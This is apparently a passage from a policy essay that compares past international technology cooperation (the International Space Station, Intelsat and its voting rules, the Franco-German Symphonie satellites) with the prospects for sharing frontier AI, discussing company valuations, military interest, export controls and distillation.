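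The most sensitive projects are the least likely to appear in a list of joint projects. Governments rarely propose to share a technology they think is too valuable, and when they do, the talks may fail before a project exists, as happened with the Baruch Plan, the American proposal of 1946 to put atomic energy under international control. Such a list therefore contains only the high-stakes cases in which governments found a way to cooperate, and it would make cooperation at high stakes look easier than it is. A better test would list everything the same governments considered sharing over some period, including what they turned down, and rate the stakes before looking at the outcomes. CERN's decision not to enter fusion is one of the few refusals that historians have examined closely.

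Like allied weapons production, Urenco and Valduc are cases in which governments cooperated on technology with very high military stakes. These cases cannot show how often governments do so, or how much harder high stakes make it. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands belonged to the same military alliance when they signed the Almelo treaty, as Britain and France did in 2010, so neither Urenco nor Valduc shows that rivals would accept such an arrangement.

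## Does the space station show that rivals can cooperate on strategic technology?

Unlike Urenco and Valduc, which brought allies together, the International Space Station brought the United States together with Russia, two years after the Soviet Union broke up, in a field with obvious military uses. The Soviet Union could send the first person into orbit because it had built powerful missiles to carry its heavy hydrogen bomb. The station is therefore a serious counterexample to the idea that rivals share only harmless work. But the partners kept most of their technology to themselves, and the United States included Russia partly because it feared that Russian missile technology might spread to other countries.

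### From allies to a former enemy

In January 1984 President Reagan told NASA to build a permanently crewed space station and invited "friends and allies" to take part. Canada, Japan and several European governments signed an agreement with the United States on 29 September 1988. Reagan had not invited the Soviet Union. In 1982 the United States had let its formal space agreements with Moscow lapse because of Soviet actions in Poland.

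On 6 December 1993 the existing partners invited Russia to join, and it accepted eleven days later. The enlarged group signed a new agreement on 29 January 1998. The Government of Canada's *Civil International Space Station Agreement Implementation Act* (1999) reproduces the text, which lists 15 governments, 11 of them European and acting together as one partner. The agreement came into force on 27 March 2001, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Space Station* (1998). Crews had been living on board since November 2000.

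Russia had more experience with space stations than the United States, which had not flown one since the 1970s. The Soviet Union had operated six Salyut stations and launched Mir, which Russia was still running. The Office of Technology Assessment's *U.S.-Russian Cooperation in Space* (1995) reports that NASA expected Russian participation to finish the redesigned station 15 months sooner, with about a quarter more usable space and room for six people instead of four. The invitation angered the other partners because American officials had decided on it without consulting them properly.

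Cost sharing explains cooperation on the station less well than it explains cooperation at CERN. In its later 1995 paper, the Office of Technology Assessment put the station's capital cost at $38 billion, including shuttle launches, while Europe, Japan and Canada expected to spend a combined $7 billion or so on their own parts. Russia's hardware saved time, but the United States paid Russia for some of it.

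### Paying Russia for restraint

American officials were worried about unpaid Russian engineers. In December 1992 the Russian authorities stopped more than 50 rocket scientists at a Moscow airport. North Korea had reportedly recruited them with promises of much higher salaries.

Russian companies could also sell technology abroad. In 1992 Russia agreed to supply India with a rocket engine that burned liquid hydrogen and the technology to make it. The United States objected that the deal broke the Missile Technology Control Regime, a 1987 arrangement among Western governments to stop the spread of missiles able to carry 500 kilograms more than 300 kilometres. Some observers doubted that such an engine would be much use in a weapon, because it takes a long time to prepare for launch, but others disagreed. In 1993 Russia gave way and withheld the technology, though it still sold India four engines.

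That September the American and Russian governments announced a $400 million contract between their space agencies and linked it to Russia's adherence to the missile regime. NASA planned to spend nearly $650 million in Russia between 1994 and 1997, by far the largest transfer of American public money to Russian organisations in those years. NASA normally avoided paying its foreign partners. Some observers disliked supporting the industry that had built Soviet missiles, but the Office of Technology Assessment expected most or all of the money to go to the parts of that industry that built spacecraft.

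The United States therefore had a security reason to cooperate. The office hoped the payments would keep Russian engineers employed at home and help sustain Russia's promise not to export missiles. But the United States had also offered another inducement, agreeing to let Russian rockets launch a limited number of American-built commercial satellites. The office counted this among Russia's most important reasons for accepting the missile rules, so it is hard to say how much the station itself contributed to Russia's restraint.

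Russia also already had long-range missiles, so the United States was not giving it a new capability. Washington worried that the missiles would spread to other countries, and staying out of a partnership would have left that danger in place. Lieshout had this kind of case in mind when he criticised Grieco for ignoring the status quo. High military stakes favoured cooperation here because the two governments could reduce a threat from third countries. They would have a different effect on two rivals that each mainly feared the other's lead.

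### How the agreement divides the station

Zhukov (1999), in *Registration and Jurisdiction Aspects of the International Space Station*, describes the negotiators' dilemma over whether to treat the station as a single object in law. They chose to divide it. Each partner registers and owns the modules and other parts it supplies, and keeps legal control over them and over its own nationals on board. This makes the station a partitioned project, unlike ITER.

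NASA is responsible overall for managing the station, fitting the parts together and setting safety requirements. The partners try to decide by consensus, but each can decide alone on design questions that affect only its own part and that the agreed plans do not cover. Each partner pays for its own part, and they try to exchange as little money as possible by bartering services. A partner that provides power or other infrastructure receives a fixed share of the time in other partners' laboratories.

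The agreement limits the station to peaceful purposes but does not define "peaceful". The partner that supplied a part decides whether a proposed use of that part is peaceful. Japan could refuse to let an American experiment into its laboratory if it thought the purpose was military, but it could not stop the United States from doing the same experiment in an American module. It also could not use this rule to deny the United States its share of the station's common resources. The partners could therefore cooperate without first agreeing on what counts as military research.

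Patent law follows the same division, treating anything that happens in a module as happening on the territory of the country that registered it. If an American astronaut invents something in the Japanese laboratory, the law treats the invention as made in Japan. European countries may each treat a European module as their own territory. This rule determines which law applies but, unlike ITER's rules, does not oblige the inventor to share the invention.

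The most restrictive rules cover technical data. Each partner must hand over the data and goods that both sides consider necessary for the work, unless doing so would break its own national laws. Partners normally share information about safety and how the parts connect without restrictions. A partner may mark other data as export-controlled or commercially confidential, and the recipient may then use it only for the station. Partners transfer classified material only if both sides agree. These confidentiality duties continue even if a partner leaves.

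Any government can formally leave the space station partnership with a year's notice. If Canada leaves, it must ensure that the United States can keep using Canadian equipment, and must supply drawings, software and spare parts in return for compensation. The agreement has no such clause for Russia, whose parts were at least as important.

### What the partners had to share

Because the station was made of separate parts, the partners could work together while sharing little of the knowledge behind each part. The Office of Technology Assessment described a similar arrangement for joint ventures with Russian companies, in which each side designs its own contribution and gives the other only the documents needed to connect the two. The office thought this would help both sides control technology transfer.

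The station also involved little military technology. Rockets that launch spacecraft have much in common with missiles, but a long-range missile also needs a warhead that survives re-entry and far more accurate guidance. The office noted that an error of ten kilometres is tolerable when putting a satellite into orbit. Living in orbit together did not require either country to reveal how it aimed its missiles.

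In the same years, the United States would not rely on Russia for launches that mattered to its armed forces. The Defense Department's policy of November 1994 allowed foreign components in its launch systems, but only if a foreign supplier could not cut off U.S. access to space. NASA accepted that risk with Russia for the station. Both cases involved the same two countries and similar rockets, so the contrast is good evidence that direct military stakes limited what the United States would share. Companies also met resistance from both governments. American firms complained that Defense Department staff sometimes had to monitor their negotiations with Russian partners, and the Russian press complained that the country was selling its technology too cheaply.

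The station's research results were a smaller source of conflict. The laboratories mostly study how near-weightlessness affects materials, living things and people. Some of this research has commercial uses, and the agreement lets partners sell their share of laboratory time, but the results were unlikely to give anyone a decisive product or weapon. In October 2026 NASA was still asking companies to propose replacement stations, according to Houston Public Media's *NASA is decommissioning the ISS* (2026). Stations are so expensive that companies might need a government customer even for valuable research, but NASA's continuing search is little evidence that governments had been sharing a rich market.

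The station is therefore a counterexample to the claim that rivals never cooperate in a field with high military stakes. It is weaker evidence against the claim that they don't share the technology that gives them an advantage, because Russia and the United States each brought knowledge it already had and shared a laboratory whose results threatened neither of them.

### Dependence when relations worsened

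The partners could not easily do without each other. Under the 1995 plans, only Russia would refuel the station and raise it as it lost height, and Russian spacecraft would serve as its lifeboats until 2002. Lockheed, an American company, was buying a module from a Russian factory to steer the station in its early stages. The United States could not afford to develop a substitute for that module or for the lifeboats. The Russian space agency needed foreign money. In 1994 it reportedly received about a quarter of the funding it had requested from its own government.

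The Office of Technology Assessment considered this reliance an unprecedented risk and warned that a sharp decline in relations could delay the station or even end the project. It expected small scientific projects to survive disputes better because they were less visible, but thought the station's prominence might protect it from brief ones.

Relations cooled much further after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. That July the head of Roscosmos, the Russian space agency, said that Russia would leave the station after 2024. The following year Russia agreed to stay until 2028, as Digital Trends' *NASA confirms ISS will host cosmonauts through 2028* reported. NASA and Roscosmos also kept flying each other's crew members. DW's *Russia, US extend joint ISS flights to 2025* quotes Roscosmos as saying that these exchanges would guarantee at least one Russian on the Russian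 segment and one American on the American segment. A problem with either side's spacecraft would be less likely to leave its equipment unattended.

The exchange has continued. On 14 July 2026 the American astronaut Anil Menon flew to the station on a Russian Soyuz with two cosmonauts, and NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, attended the launch, according to Fortune's *NASA and Russia launch joint crew to International Space Station* (2026). *Russia Agrees to ISS Operations, Seat-Swaps, Through 2030* (2026) reports that Isaacman and the head of Roscosmos, Dmitry Bakanov, agreed then to operate the station through 2030, and that NASA confirmed the agreement.

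Trust explains little of this cooperation, since the two governments had very little left. In 1982, when their joint space projects were small and neither relied on the other's hardware, the United States let its agreements with Moscow lapse over Poland. Forty years later, a much worse quarrel did not end their work on the station. The most plausible reason for the difference is that each now relied on the other's hardware, though people were also living on board and both governments had spent decades building the station. The United States had accepted this arrangement in 1993 because the Soviet Union was gone and Washington wanted the new Russia to succeed.

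### China and the end of the station

China has never been a partner in the space station. Since 2011 a clause in NASA's funding law, known as the Wolf Amendment, has barred the agency from direct cooperation with China except under strict conditions. The law cannot be the original reason for China's absence, because the partners invited only Russia in 1993. China had much less to offer than Russia at the time, as it did not send a person into orbit until 2003, and it had more to learn. The United States was still open to some space business with China, and in January 1995 it concluded an agreement on Chinese satellite launches that was much more liberal than the one it had with Russia.

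Even without the American law, any one partner could keep China out, because a country outside the partnership can use a laboratory on the station only if all the partners agree. Exclusion may have protected some American technology, but China still built its own station, Tiangong, and completed its three main modules in 2022.

Rivalry with China now gives American politicians a reason to keep the station going. NASA plans to bring it down in late 2030, but in March 2026 a Senate committee approved a bill to extend its life to 30 September 2032. According to *Congress wants the International Space Station to keep flying until 2032*, the committee wanted to avoid "ceding leadership to China" before commercial stations were ready. Under the bill, NASA could begin to retire the station only after a commercial replacement had proved itself for a full year, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's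 *Commerce Committee Passes Landmark NASA Authorization Act*. The bill still needed the approval of the full Senate, the House and the president.

The station's age may settle the matter sooner. In June, worsening leaks led NASA astronauts to shelter briefly, which complicated the plans for an extension (Turner 2026, *NASA astronauts briefly shelter in 'safe haven' procedure following worsening leaks*). As of May, two months before Bakanov's agreement with Isaacman, the Russian government's formal approval ran only to 2028 (Interfax 2026, *Russia's foreign partners in ISS project extend station's operations until 2030*).

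The partners do not plan to build another station together. Bakanov said in April that Russia and the Americans would each have their own station, with Russia building a national one, though he hoped the two countries could still dock with each other's craft and run joint experiments (Interfax, *Russia, U.S. have field for post-ISS space cooperation*, 2026). Both governments have repeatedly extended the shared station's operation while their replacements were unfinished. If those replacements are completed, neither country will need the other's hardware to keep people in orbit.

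## Do satellite consortia show that a profitable technology can be shared?

Governments and companies expected communications satellites to make money from the start, whereas nobody expected the space station to earn much. Armed forces wanted the satellites too, and the United States was far ahead in the technology. Yet in August 1964 it joined its allies in founding Intelsat, a consortium to own and run a single worldwide system. Intelsat is the strongest evidence that countries can share a technology with high commercial stakes. It is weaker evidence that rivals can do so, and its members shared the satellites and the income from them more readily than the skills needed to build and launch them.

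### Why the United States took partners

In 1960 AT&T, which carried almost all international telephone calls from the United States, told the American regulator that it planned a global satellite system. According to Whalen's *Communications Satellites*, the proposal surprised the government because it had no policy on the subject. The fullest account of what followed is Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). It proposes copying Intelsat, the satellite consortium, to govern AI, so Forethought has an interest in the consortium's success.

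One motive was prestige. In April 1961, two days after the Soviet Union put Yuri Gagarin into orbit, President Kennedy asked his aides how the United States could win the space race. Vice President Johnson recommended a moon landing and a global satellite system. The United States was behind in crewed flight but ahead in communications satellites, so the satellite system offered a quicker victory.

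The American government also wanted to reach poorer countries before the Soviet Union did. In *Letter to the Vice President*, Kennedy (1961) asked for a service that gave particular attention to "newly developing nations". Officials hoped that satellites would spread American culture, keep these countries from turning communist and loosen their ties to the former colonial powers.

AT&T's plan would not have done this. The company was working on satellites in medium orbits, which move across the sky and need expensive ground stations to follow them. Most telephone traffic ran between the United States and Europe, so AT&T had little commercial reason to serve anyone else. In 1962 Congress passed a law that created a private company, COMSAT, to build the system with other countries. The law was "aimed squarely at AT&T", according to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission. Existing communications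 companies received half of COMSAT's shares and the public the other half. The companies that might have lobbied against sharing therefore stood to gain from it, and none yet had a satellite business to lose.

Grosselin argues that three American administrations put collaboration, especially with newly independent countries, ahead of short-term profit. That is fair, but the profit depended partly on collaboration. The United States had the rockets, the satellites and the money to act alone, and COMSAT ordered its first satellite before any foreign government had signed. But international calls also needed ground stations abroad, which other countries had to build or allow Americans to build, and an international body in which each country had one vote decided which radio frequencies satellites could use.

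The American lead was therefore worth much less without partners, so commercial value did not discourage governments from cooperating. This makes Intelsat weaker evidence about technologies that a country can profit from by itself.

European governments had less reason to be enthusiastic because, as the historian Hugh Slotten told the University of Otago, they already had undersea cables to their colonies and former colonies. They considered threatening to build a rival system but concluded that they lacked the technology, so they decided to negotiate together for the best terms they could get. The French said repeatedly that "strong national interests" were involved and that they could not treat satellites as only a telecommunications matter.

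### Who could outvote whom

Intelsat's founders agreed on interim rules in 1964 and promised to negotiate permanent ones later. The American position paper for the talks, in the State Department's *Energy, Diplomacy, and Global Issues*, shows why this suited Washington. Officials thought their bargaining power might be "at its peak" while the United States had a monopoly on the rockets and the satellite technology. They also expected the Europeans to demand assurances about the permanent organisation in return for letting an American company run the interim one, as COMSAT went on to do.

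Under the interim rules, each member had a quota that set both its share of the costs and its number of votes, so countries that paid more had more votes, unlike at CERN. The quotas were based on estimates of international telephone traffic, but long-distance calls within a country also counted, which helped the United States because of Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico. The *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (UK Treaty Series, 1966) gives the United States 61 percent, Britain 8.4, and France and West Germany 6.1 each. The Western European members together had 30.5 percent, while Canada, Australia and Japan had 8.5 between them. The planners expected to spend $200 million, so the American share would be $122 million.

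The committee that governed Intelsat tried to agree unanimously. If it failed, the number of votes required depended on the subject.

| Decision | Votes needed at the start | Could the United States decide it alone? | Could a united Europe block it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary business | A majority of votes cast | Yes, if enough members attended | No |
| Fourteen important matters | 73.5 (the largest member's votes plus 12.5) | No | Yes |
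| Four of the fourteen, after 60 days without agreement | 69.5 (the largest member's votes plus 8.5) | No | No |

The fourteen matters included budgets, large contracts, charges for using the satellites and the terms for new members. The United States could block any of them, because the other members together had only 39 votes. It needed some European support to pass one, since Canada, Australia and Japan had only 8.5 of the 12.5 extra votes required.

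Blocking was hard for the Europeans. They needed more than 26.5 votes, and Britain, France and West Germany together had 20.6. Italy and Switzerland would have brought the total to only 24.8, so they would have needed Belgium and Spain as well, for a total of 27.

After 60 days, a proposal needed fewer votes if it concerned the type of satellite, budgets, contracts or launches for the initial system. The United States then needed only 8.5 votes beyond its own, exactly the number that Canada, Australia and Japan had together. American negotiators had insisted on including these three countries as a counterweight to Europe. Europe could therefore delay the satellites for two months, but could stop them only by winning over at least one of the three.

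New members could take up to 17 percent of the quotas in total, and the founders' shares would shrink in proportion. The American share could therefore fall only to 50.6 percent, which guaranteed a majority. (Forethought puts the original share at 60.1 percent, but 83 percent of that is just under half, so the treaty's figure fits the guarantee better.)

Admitting new members would weaken Europe more than the United States. If newcomers held 10 percent of the votes, the United States would have 54.9 percent, Europe 27.5, and Canada, Australia and Japan 7.7 together. An important decision would need 67.4 percent, and the United States could get 72.6 without Europe if the newcomers and the other three countries supported it. Europe would lose its power to block decisions once newcomers friendly to Washington held about 4.4 percent.

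According to Forethought, the committee made most decisions unanimously. The rules probably mattered mainly because every member knew what would happen if the talks failed. The rules gave the Europeans enough influence to make joining worthwhile and left the United States in control of the choices it cared about most.

### Results, and a smaller American share

COMSAT launched Intelsat's first satellite, Early Bird, on 6 April 1965, less than eight months after the agreement. The satellite offered almost ten times the capacity of the undersea telephone cables at about a tenth of the price. Intelsat achieved global coverage in July 1969, days before half a billion people watched the moon landing. This was well over a year after the agreement's target of late 1967, but the delay was short compared with ITER's. Membership grew from eleven countries to more than a hundred by COMSAT's fifteenth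 anniversary (COMSAT 1978).

The permanent rules took much longer to negotiate. In 1964, governments went from their first joint meeting in Rome to a signed agreement in about six months. Talks on the permanent rules began in February 1969 and produced a text in May 1971. This difference fits Fearon's argument that states bargain harder over long-lasting terms. But the later talks also involved many more members, and Europeans had more technology of their own by then, so we can't attribute the delay to one cause.

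The new agreement, published in the UN Treaty Series as *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1981), came into force on 12 February 1973. It limited any one governor on the board to 40 percent of the votes, however much that member used the satellites. Important decisions required either two-thirds of the votes, cast by at least four governors, or the agreement of all but three governors, regardless of their share of the votes. The United States lost its guaranteed veto because, although it could prevent a two-thirds majority with 40 percent, the other governors could still overrule it unless at least three of them took its side. COMSAT also gave up its role as manager by 1979.

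The United States kept its promise to renegotiate, despite Fearon's concern about promises from a stronger partner, and accepted a smaller role, as it had expected to. But it had little reason to refuse, because it had already achieved its main aims of choosing the type of satellite and reaching poorer countries first, and its lead was shrinking anyway. By 1984 its investment share, which depended on use, had fallen to 23.1 percent, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *International Cooperation and Competition in Civilian Space Activities* (1985).

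### What members did not share

Military use caused trouble early. In March 1964 American officials visited London, Paris, Bonn and Rome to discuss a plan for COMSAT's satellites to serve paying customers as well as the US government, including its armed forces. The European governments called this a "political non-starter". Sweden and Austria, both neutral, reportedly said they could not take part in a system half reserved for the American military.

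The solution was to separate the two uses. The United States built its own defence satellites for its most sensitive messages and used the commercial network for ordinary government business. Sweden and Austria joined Intelsat. The permanent agreement also barred Intelsat from supplying specialised services, such as navigation, for military purposes.

Some satellite systems did not fully separate military from commercial use. In 1976 COMSAT launched the Marisat satellites to serve the US Navy and commercial ships. Three years later governments set up Inmarsat, a shipping consortium similar to Intelsat, which began by leasing capacity on Marisat and similar European satellites. Customers apparently did not mind sharing a satellite with a navy if the consortium did not own it.

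Rockets were also sensitive, since the ones that carried the early satellites were converted missiles. The 1964 agreement required contractors to disclose inventions and technical data from Intelsat's work to the committee, and any member could use them without paying royalties, except for anything to do with launchers. This right covered only Intelsat's own satellites, so a French or German company could not use the information royalty-free to build a competing system.

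American export controls went further. In July 1966 the White House offered to help ELDO, the European rocket organisation, but *Policy Concerning US Cooperation with the European Launcher Development Organization (ELDO)* (Rostow, 1966) tied the offer to American policies on satellites and on the spread of missiles. Walt Rostow was President Johnson's national security adviser. A year later, *Policy Concerning U.S. Assistance in the Development of Foreign Communications Satellite Capabilities* (Rostow, 1967) let officials refuse to export satellites, rockets, detailed drawings or launch services if another country would use them in a way that conflicted with the single global system, or to build military satellites that conflicted with the American ones. It made an exception for information that contractors had to disclose under Intelsat's rules.

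The United States was therefore generous to its allies as members of Intelsat but restrictive towards them as possible competitors. Its export controls protected both American security and Intelsat's monopoly. According to Forethought, the controls also made it hard for Intelsat to get technical information from American military satellite programmes.

Allied industries gained little from Intelsat's satellites at first. Intelsat had a weak form of fair return. Its committee had to choose the best equipment at the best price, and it spread contracts in proportion to members' quotas only when bids were comparable. Companies outside the United States received none of the work on the first generation of satellites, 3 percent on the second and 6 percent on the third, although their countries started with 39 percent of the quotas. Their share rose to between 28 and 37 percent for the fourth. These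 figures come from the CIA's *The Symphonie Communications Satellite Program* (1970), which gives the low early shares as one reason France and West Germany wanted their own satellite.

### The dispute over Symphonie

France and West Germany agreed in June 1967 to build two communications satellites called Symphonie. They hoped to improve European technology and win more Intelsat contracts, and France in particular wanted more political influence with the superpowers and poorer countries. Both governments already belonged to Intelsat, whose members had committed to a single system.

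At first the two governments described Symphonie as purely experimental, which would have made it eligible for American help. Within months French officials were saying privately that it was the first stage of a working system. Other Intelsat members had a commercial reason to object, because Intelsat had to cover its own costs and a government-subsidized regional system could take its customers. They also worried about radio interference, though experience later suggested that it could be avoided.

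In the negotiations over Intelsat's permanent rules, France, with support from Japan and other European countries, won a concession that let members set up regional systems if these were technically compatible and did not cause Intelsat significant economic harm. Members still disagreed about what counted as a region. France wanted the term to cover countries with a shared language and history, such as France and French-speaking Africa.

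The Symphonie satellites had more trouble. In 1970 the partners failed to obtain several important components from American manufacturers; the CIA's memorandum does not explain why. They had promised each other equal shares of the contracts, so they repeatedly had to redistribute the work. The estimated cost rose from $40 million to almost $130 million. The partners had designed Symphonie to fly on ELDO's Europa II rocket, and when ELDO's members cancelled it, engineers had to adapt the satellites to an American rocket, as *The utilization programme for the Symphonie satellite* describes.

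NASA launched the Symphonie satellites from Florida in December 1974 and August 1975. Inventing Europe's *The unfinished Symphonie* reports that NASA's contract allowed only experimental and humanitarian uses, which ended the plan to compete with Intelsat. By then Intelsat's own rules allowed regional systems after a review, so the American condition appears to have been stricter than the treaty required.

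The dispute is good evidence that commercial stakes limited cooperation between close allies. The same countries shared Intelsat, and the technology was nearly the same. The difference was that Symphonie would have competed with a system in which the United States had the largest share.

The condition gave Europeans another reason to want their own rocket, though Symphonie's designers had planned from the beginning to use a European one. By 1985, Ariane, Europe's next rocket, competed directly with American launchers. Intelsat used Ariane to launch some of its fifth generation of satellites.

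### Competition and privatisation

Intelsat had competitors almost as soon as the permanent rules came into force. Canada launched a domestic satellite in 1972, and American companies did the same in 1974. Regional systems followed, including the European consortium Eutelsat, which began operating in 1982. In 1984 President Reagan decided to allow American companies to compete with Intelsat internationally. In 1988 telephone companies laid the first fibre-optic cable across the Atlantic, which took away satellites' large price advantage.

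Competition was a particular problem because Intelsat had to charge the same price for the same service in every country, so when it cut prices to keep customers in rich countries, it had to cut them in poor ones too. The end of the Cold War also removed much of Washington's interest in winning over poorer countries through satellites. Members privatised Intelsat in 2001.

This ending partly supports the view that high commercial stakes make a technology hard to share. As the market grew, more companies wanted to enter it, and the government that had created the shared monopoly came to prefer competition. But Intelsat had been a commercial venture for 36 years by then, and new technology can end a private monopoly just as easily. The United States' diplomatic reason to share better explains Intelsat's long life, and the members' support weakened when that reason disappeared.

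### The Soviet Union and China

The 1964 agreement was open to any member of the International Telecommunication Union, the body that coordinates radio frequencies, including the Soviet Union. The United States had invited the Soviet government to talks several times since February 1963. In February 1964, just as the United States was starting to negotiate with Europe, the Soviet government agreed to discuss a global system.

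American officials were willing to let the Soviet Union join but not help write the rules. Abram Chayes, the State Department's legal adviser, recommended waiting until June, when he wrote that the talks with Europe should be far enough along that "the risks of Soviet participation would be minimal". Officials had also avoided negotiating through the United Nations, partly because they feared that the Soviet Union would cause delays.

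The Soviet Union stayed out of Intelsat because most of its long-distance calls were domestic, so it had less use for a global system, and votes based on international traffic would have given it little influence. It also had its own communications satellites by 1965. In 1968 it proposed a separate consortium, Intersputnik, which launched in 1971 and stayed small. Yet by 1985 the Soviet government was buying capacity from Intelsat, as a customer without a share or a vote.

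The People's Republic of China went further and joined Intelsat in August 1977, although the United States did not establish full diplomatic relations with Beijing until 1979. The government in Taiwan had represented the Republic of China in Intelsat until it withdrew in December 1976. Vietnam's communist government, which had defeated an American ally in 1975, announced in 1978 that it would keep the country's membership.

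These cases show that governments on bad terms can belong to the same commercial consortium, but not that rivals can develop a valuable technology together. China joined thirteen years after the founders had agreed on the main principles. By then the satellites were in service and other countries were building their own. In 1984 China was not among the nine members with an investment share of 3 percent or more, so it had little say in what Intelsat built.

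China and the Soviet Union gained a useful service that neither could use to overtake the United States. Powell's argument would predict that the American government could accept this. Sharing satellite and rocket designs with a strong rival would have been a harder test, and the American government did not offer to share them even with France and West Germany.

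## How do the stakes in frontier AI compare?

Frontier AI is a harder case for cooperation than communications satellites. Forethought recommends Intelsat as a model, but accepts that advanced AI has larger benefits and more important military uses. On almost every mechanism that links stakes to cooperation, AI looks harder to share than particle physics or fusion. But a lead in AI may not last long, which would make it worth less. Some of AI's dangers also threaten all rival governments, which gives them a reason to cooperate that they never had with colliders.

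### What the companies are worth

Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, first sold shares to the public in November 2026. It raised about $81 billion by selling 980 million shares at $83 each, and the stock market valued the company at roughly $1.75 trillion at the end of the first day, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). The sale raised more than twice Europe's €25.8 billion contribution to ITER and about 16 times the highest 1995 cost estimate for the Large Hadron Collider.

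A company's market value is a fair guide to its commercial stake because it reflects the profit that investors expect. But it can change quickly. Anthropic was worth $2.01 trillion when trading opened and about $260 billion less by the close, and some investors fear that the industry is in a bubble. Still, companies and governments act on what they expect, so even mistaken expectations will make firms reluctant to share until somebody finds out they are wrong.

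The technology also belongs to these companies. Public laboratories had done most of the research that CERN and ITER built on, so governments could pool it without asking anyone's permission. A government that wanted to contribute the best American models to a joint laboratory would have to buy them, or persuade or force their owners to hand them over. Unlike the telephone companies that took shares in COMSAT, Anthropic already has a business to lose, and its owners now include members of the public. Revell (2026) reports in *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* that the company set aside up to 20 percent of the shares on offer for small investors.

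High cost was the best rival explanation for cooperation in physics, and frontier AI is very expensive. The International Energy Agency expects about $4 trillion of investment related to data centres by 2030, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026). Governments would have a strong reason to look for partners if they were paying, but in the United States private investors pay for most of it, so Washington has little need for foreign money. Cost still leads countries that trail in AI to cooperate, as in the European Union's plans for shared computing centres.

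The United States does need other things from its allies. Forethought argues that the country depends on them more for advanced AI than it did for satellites, and Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. The parallel with its need for foreign ground stations in the 1960s is limited, though, because American companies have so far been able to buy the chips without giving anyone a say in their models.

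### What armed forces expect

On 9 January 2026 the US Secretary of Defense ordered the American military to become an "AI-first" fighting force. Singh (2026), in *A Pentagon Memo Called It an "Arms Race." That Was the Point*, points out that the memorandum mentions "the AI arms race" only in passing, in a section on system architecture, as if nobody disputed that there was one. Singh argues that only the AI companies can measure who is ahead, and that they profit from the belief that the race is close. That may be right, but it does little to reduce the military stake, which depends on what a government expects to gain, and a government that believes it is in a race will guard its technology whether or not its rival is racing.

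Armed forces are interested in frontier AI because, for example, a model that finds flaws in software can help defenders repair them and attackers break in. In November 2026 Anthropic released one underlying model in two forms (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research have to apply for Mythos. CERN's members, by contrast, have had no comparable reason to regret publishing their results.

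The American government also tries to keep rivals from getting the necessary hardware. In November 2026 the most advanced Nvidia chip that Chinese companies could buy under licence was the H200, which is not Nvidia's best. That month the Commerce Department tightened the rules, including those for data centres outside China where Chinese companies rent computing power. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, called an American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. It would be odd for the same government to train a model jointly with China, since that would give China the computing power that the controls withhold.

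AI could also widen a country's lead. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) describe how AI systems could speed up AI research, so that each generation helps build the next. They think this may already be starting, since AI agents do much of the engineering. Fearon argued that some gains make promises of later compensation unreliable, and AI would then be an extreme case.

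Analysts disagree about how much such a lead would matter in war. Some fear that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, could find a rival's submarines and mobile missiles, removing its ability to retaliate. Rendall and colleagues note that Fearon doubts this because countermeasures could defeat such methods. If Fearon is right, nuclear weapons will keep war between the great powers too destructive to consider, and governments should worry less about a partner's gains, as Powell's model predicts. But governments would need to be confident of this before they shared anything, which is hard when nobody has seen a superintelligent system.

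### How quickly others copy

A trained AI model is a set of files, so someone who stole them would have the finished product and would need only enough chips to run it. By contrast, Abdul Qadeer Khan's access to centrifuge designs gave Pakistan a starting point, and its engineers then had to learn to make the machines.

Rivals can also copy much of a model's ability without stealing the model itself, by training their own model on its answers, which is called distillation. Elbaum (2026) argues in *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away* that adversaries do not need to break into the American military's systems, because they can distill the publicly released models those systems are built on. By May 2026 a White House memorandum had accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal American AI, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship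 summit* (2026).

In September three American security agencies went further and named six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competitors. Chinese officials reportedly defended it as a standard technique. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) quotes one American official who considered it the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one of several factors.

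Urenco's owners can let a partner use sealed centrifuges without revealing the technology inside. An AI model can't be shared this way, because a partner with no access to its files could still use its outputs to help train a competitor, a method called distillation.

Easy copying also makes a lead worth less. The best Chinese models are only months behind the best American ones. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear history for AI. In one of them, Toby Ord notes that spies got past the secrecy of the American atomic bomb project, and he concludes that rivals would stay close behind in AI even under similar security. If so, a government would give up less by sharing than it thinks. The United States reasoned this way when it declassified parts of its laser fusion programme. So far, it has responded to leaks in AI by tightening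 control. One explanation is that a few months matter more when the technology can improve itself.

### One system for every purpose

Governments have often cooperated in a sensitive field by finding a harmless part of it to share, as CERN's founders did when they chose accelerators over reactors. Frontier AI is much harder to divide this way. Hatz reports that the usual objection to the nuclear analogy is that nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, while AI has uses throughout the economy. A model that is very good at writing commercial software will also be good at finding weaknesses in other people's software. Anthropic's two releases give different users access to the same technology. A partner that held the model's files could run the model without the company's restrictions.

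A frontier AI model can have both military and commercial value. A defence ministry therefore has an interest in a model that an industry ministry wants to share, and neither can promise that the shared version will be used only for civilian purposes. A ban like CERN's on military work would be easy to write for an AI laboratory, but it would not do much. CERN's ban works because the laboratory's physics has few military uses.

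Members of a joint laboratory would also have reason to quarrel over the use of its chips. They could all have a copy of the same model, but a chip working on one member's problem is not available for another's. Whoever set the priorities would in effect decide which country's industry or armed forces benefited first.

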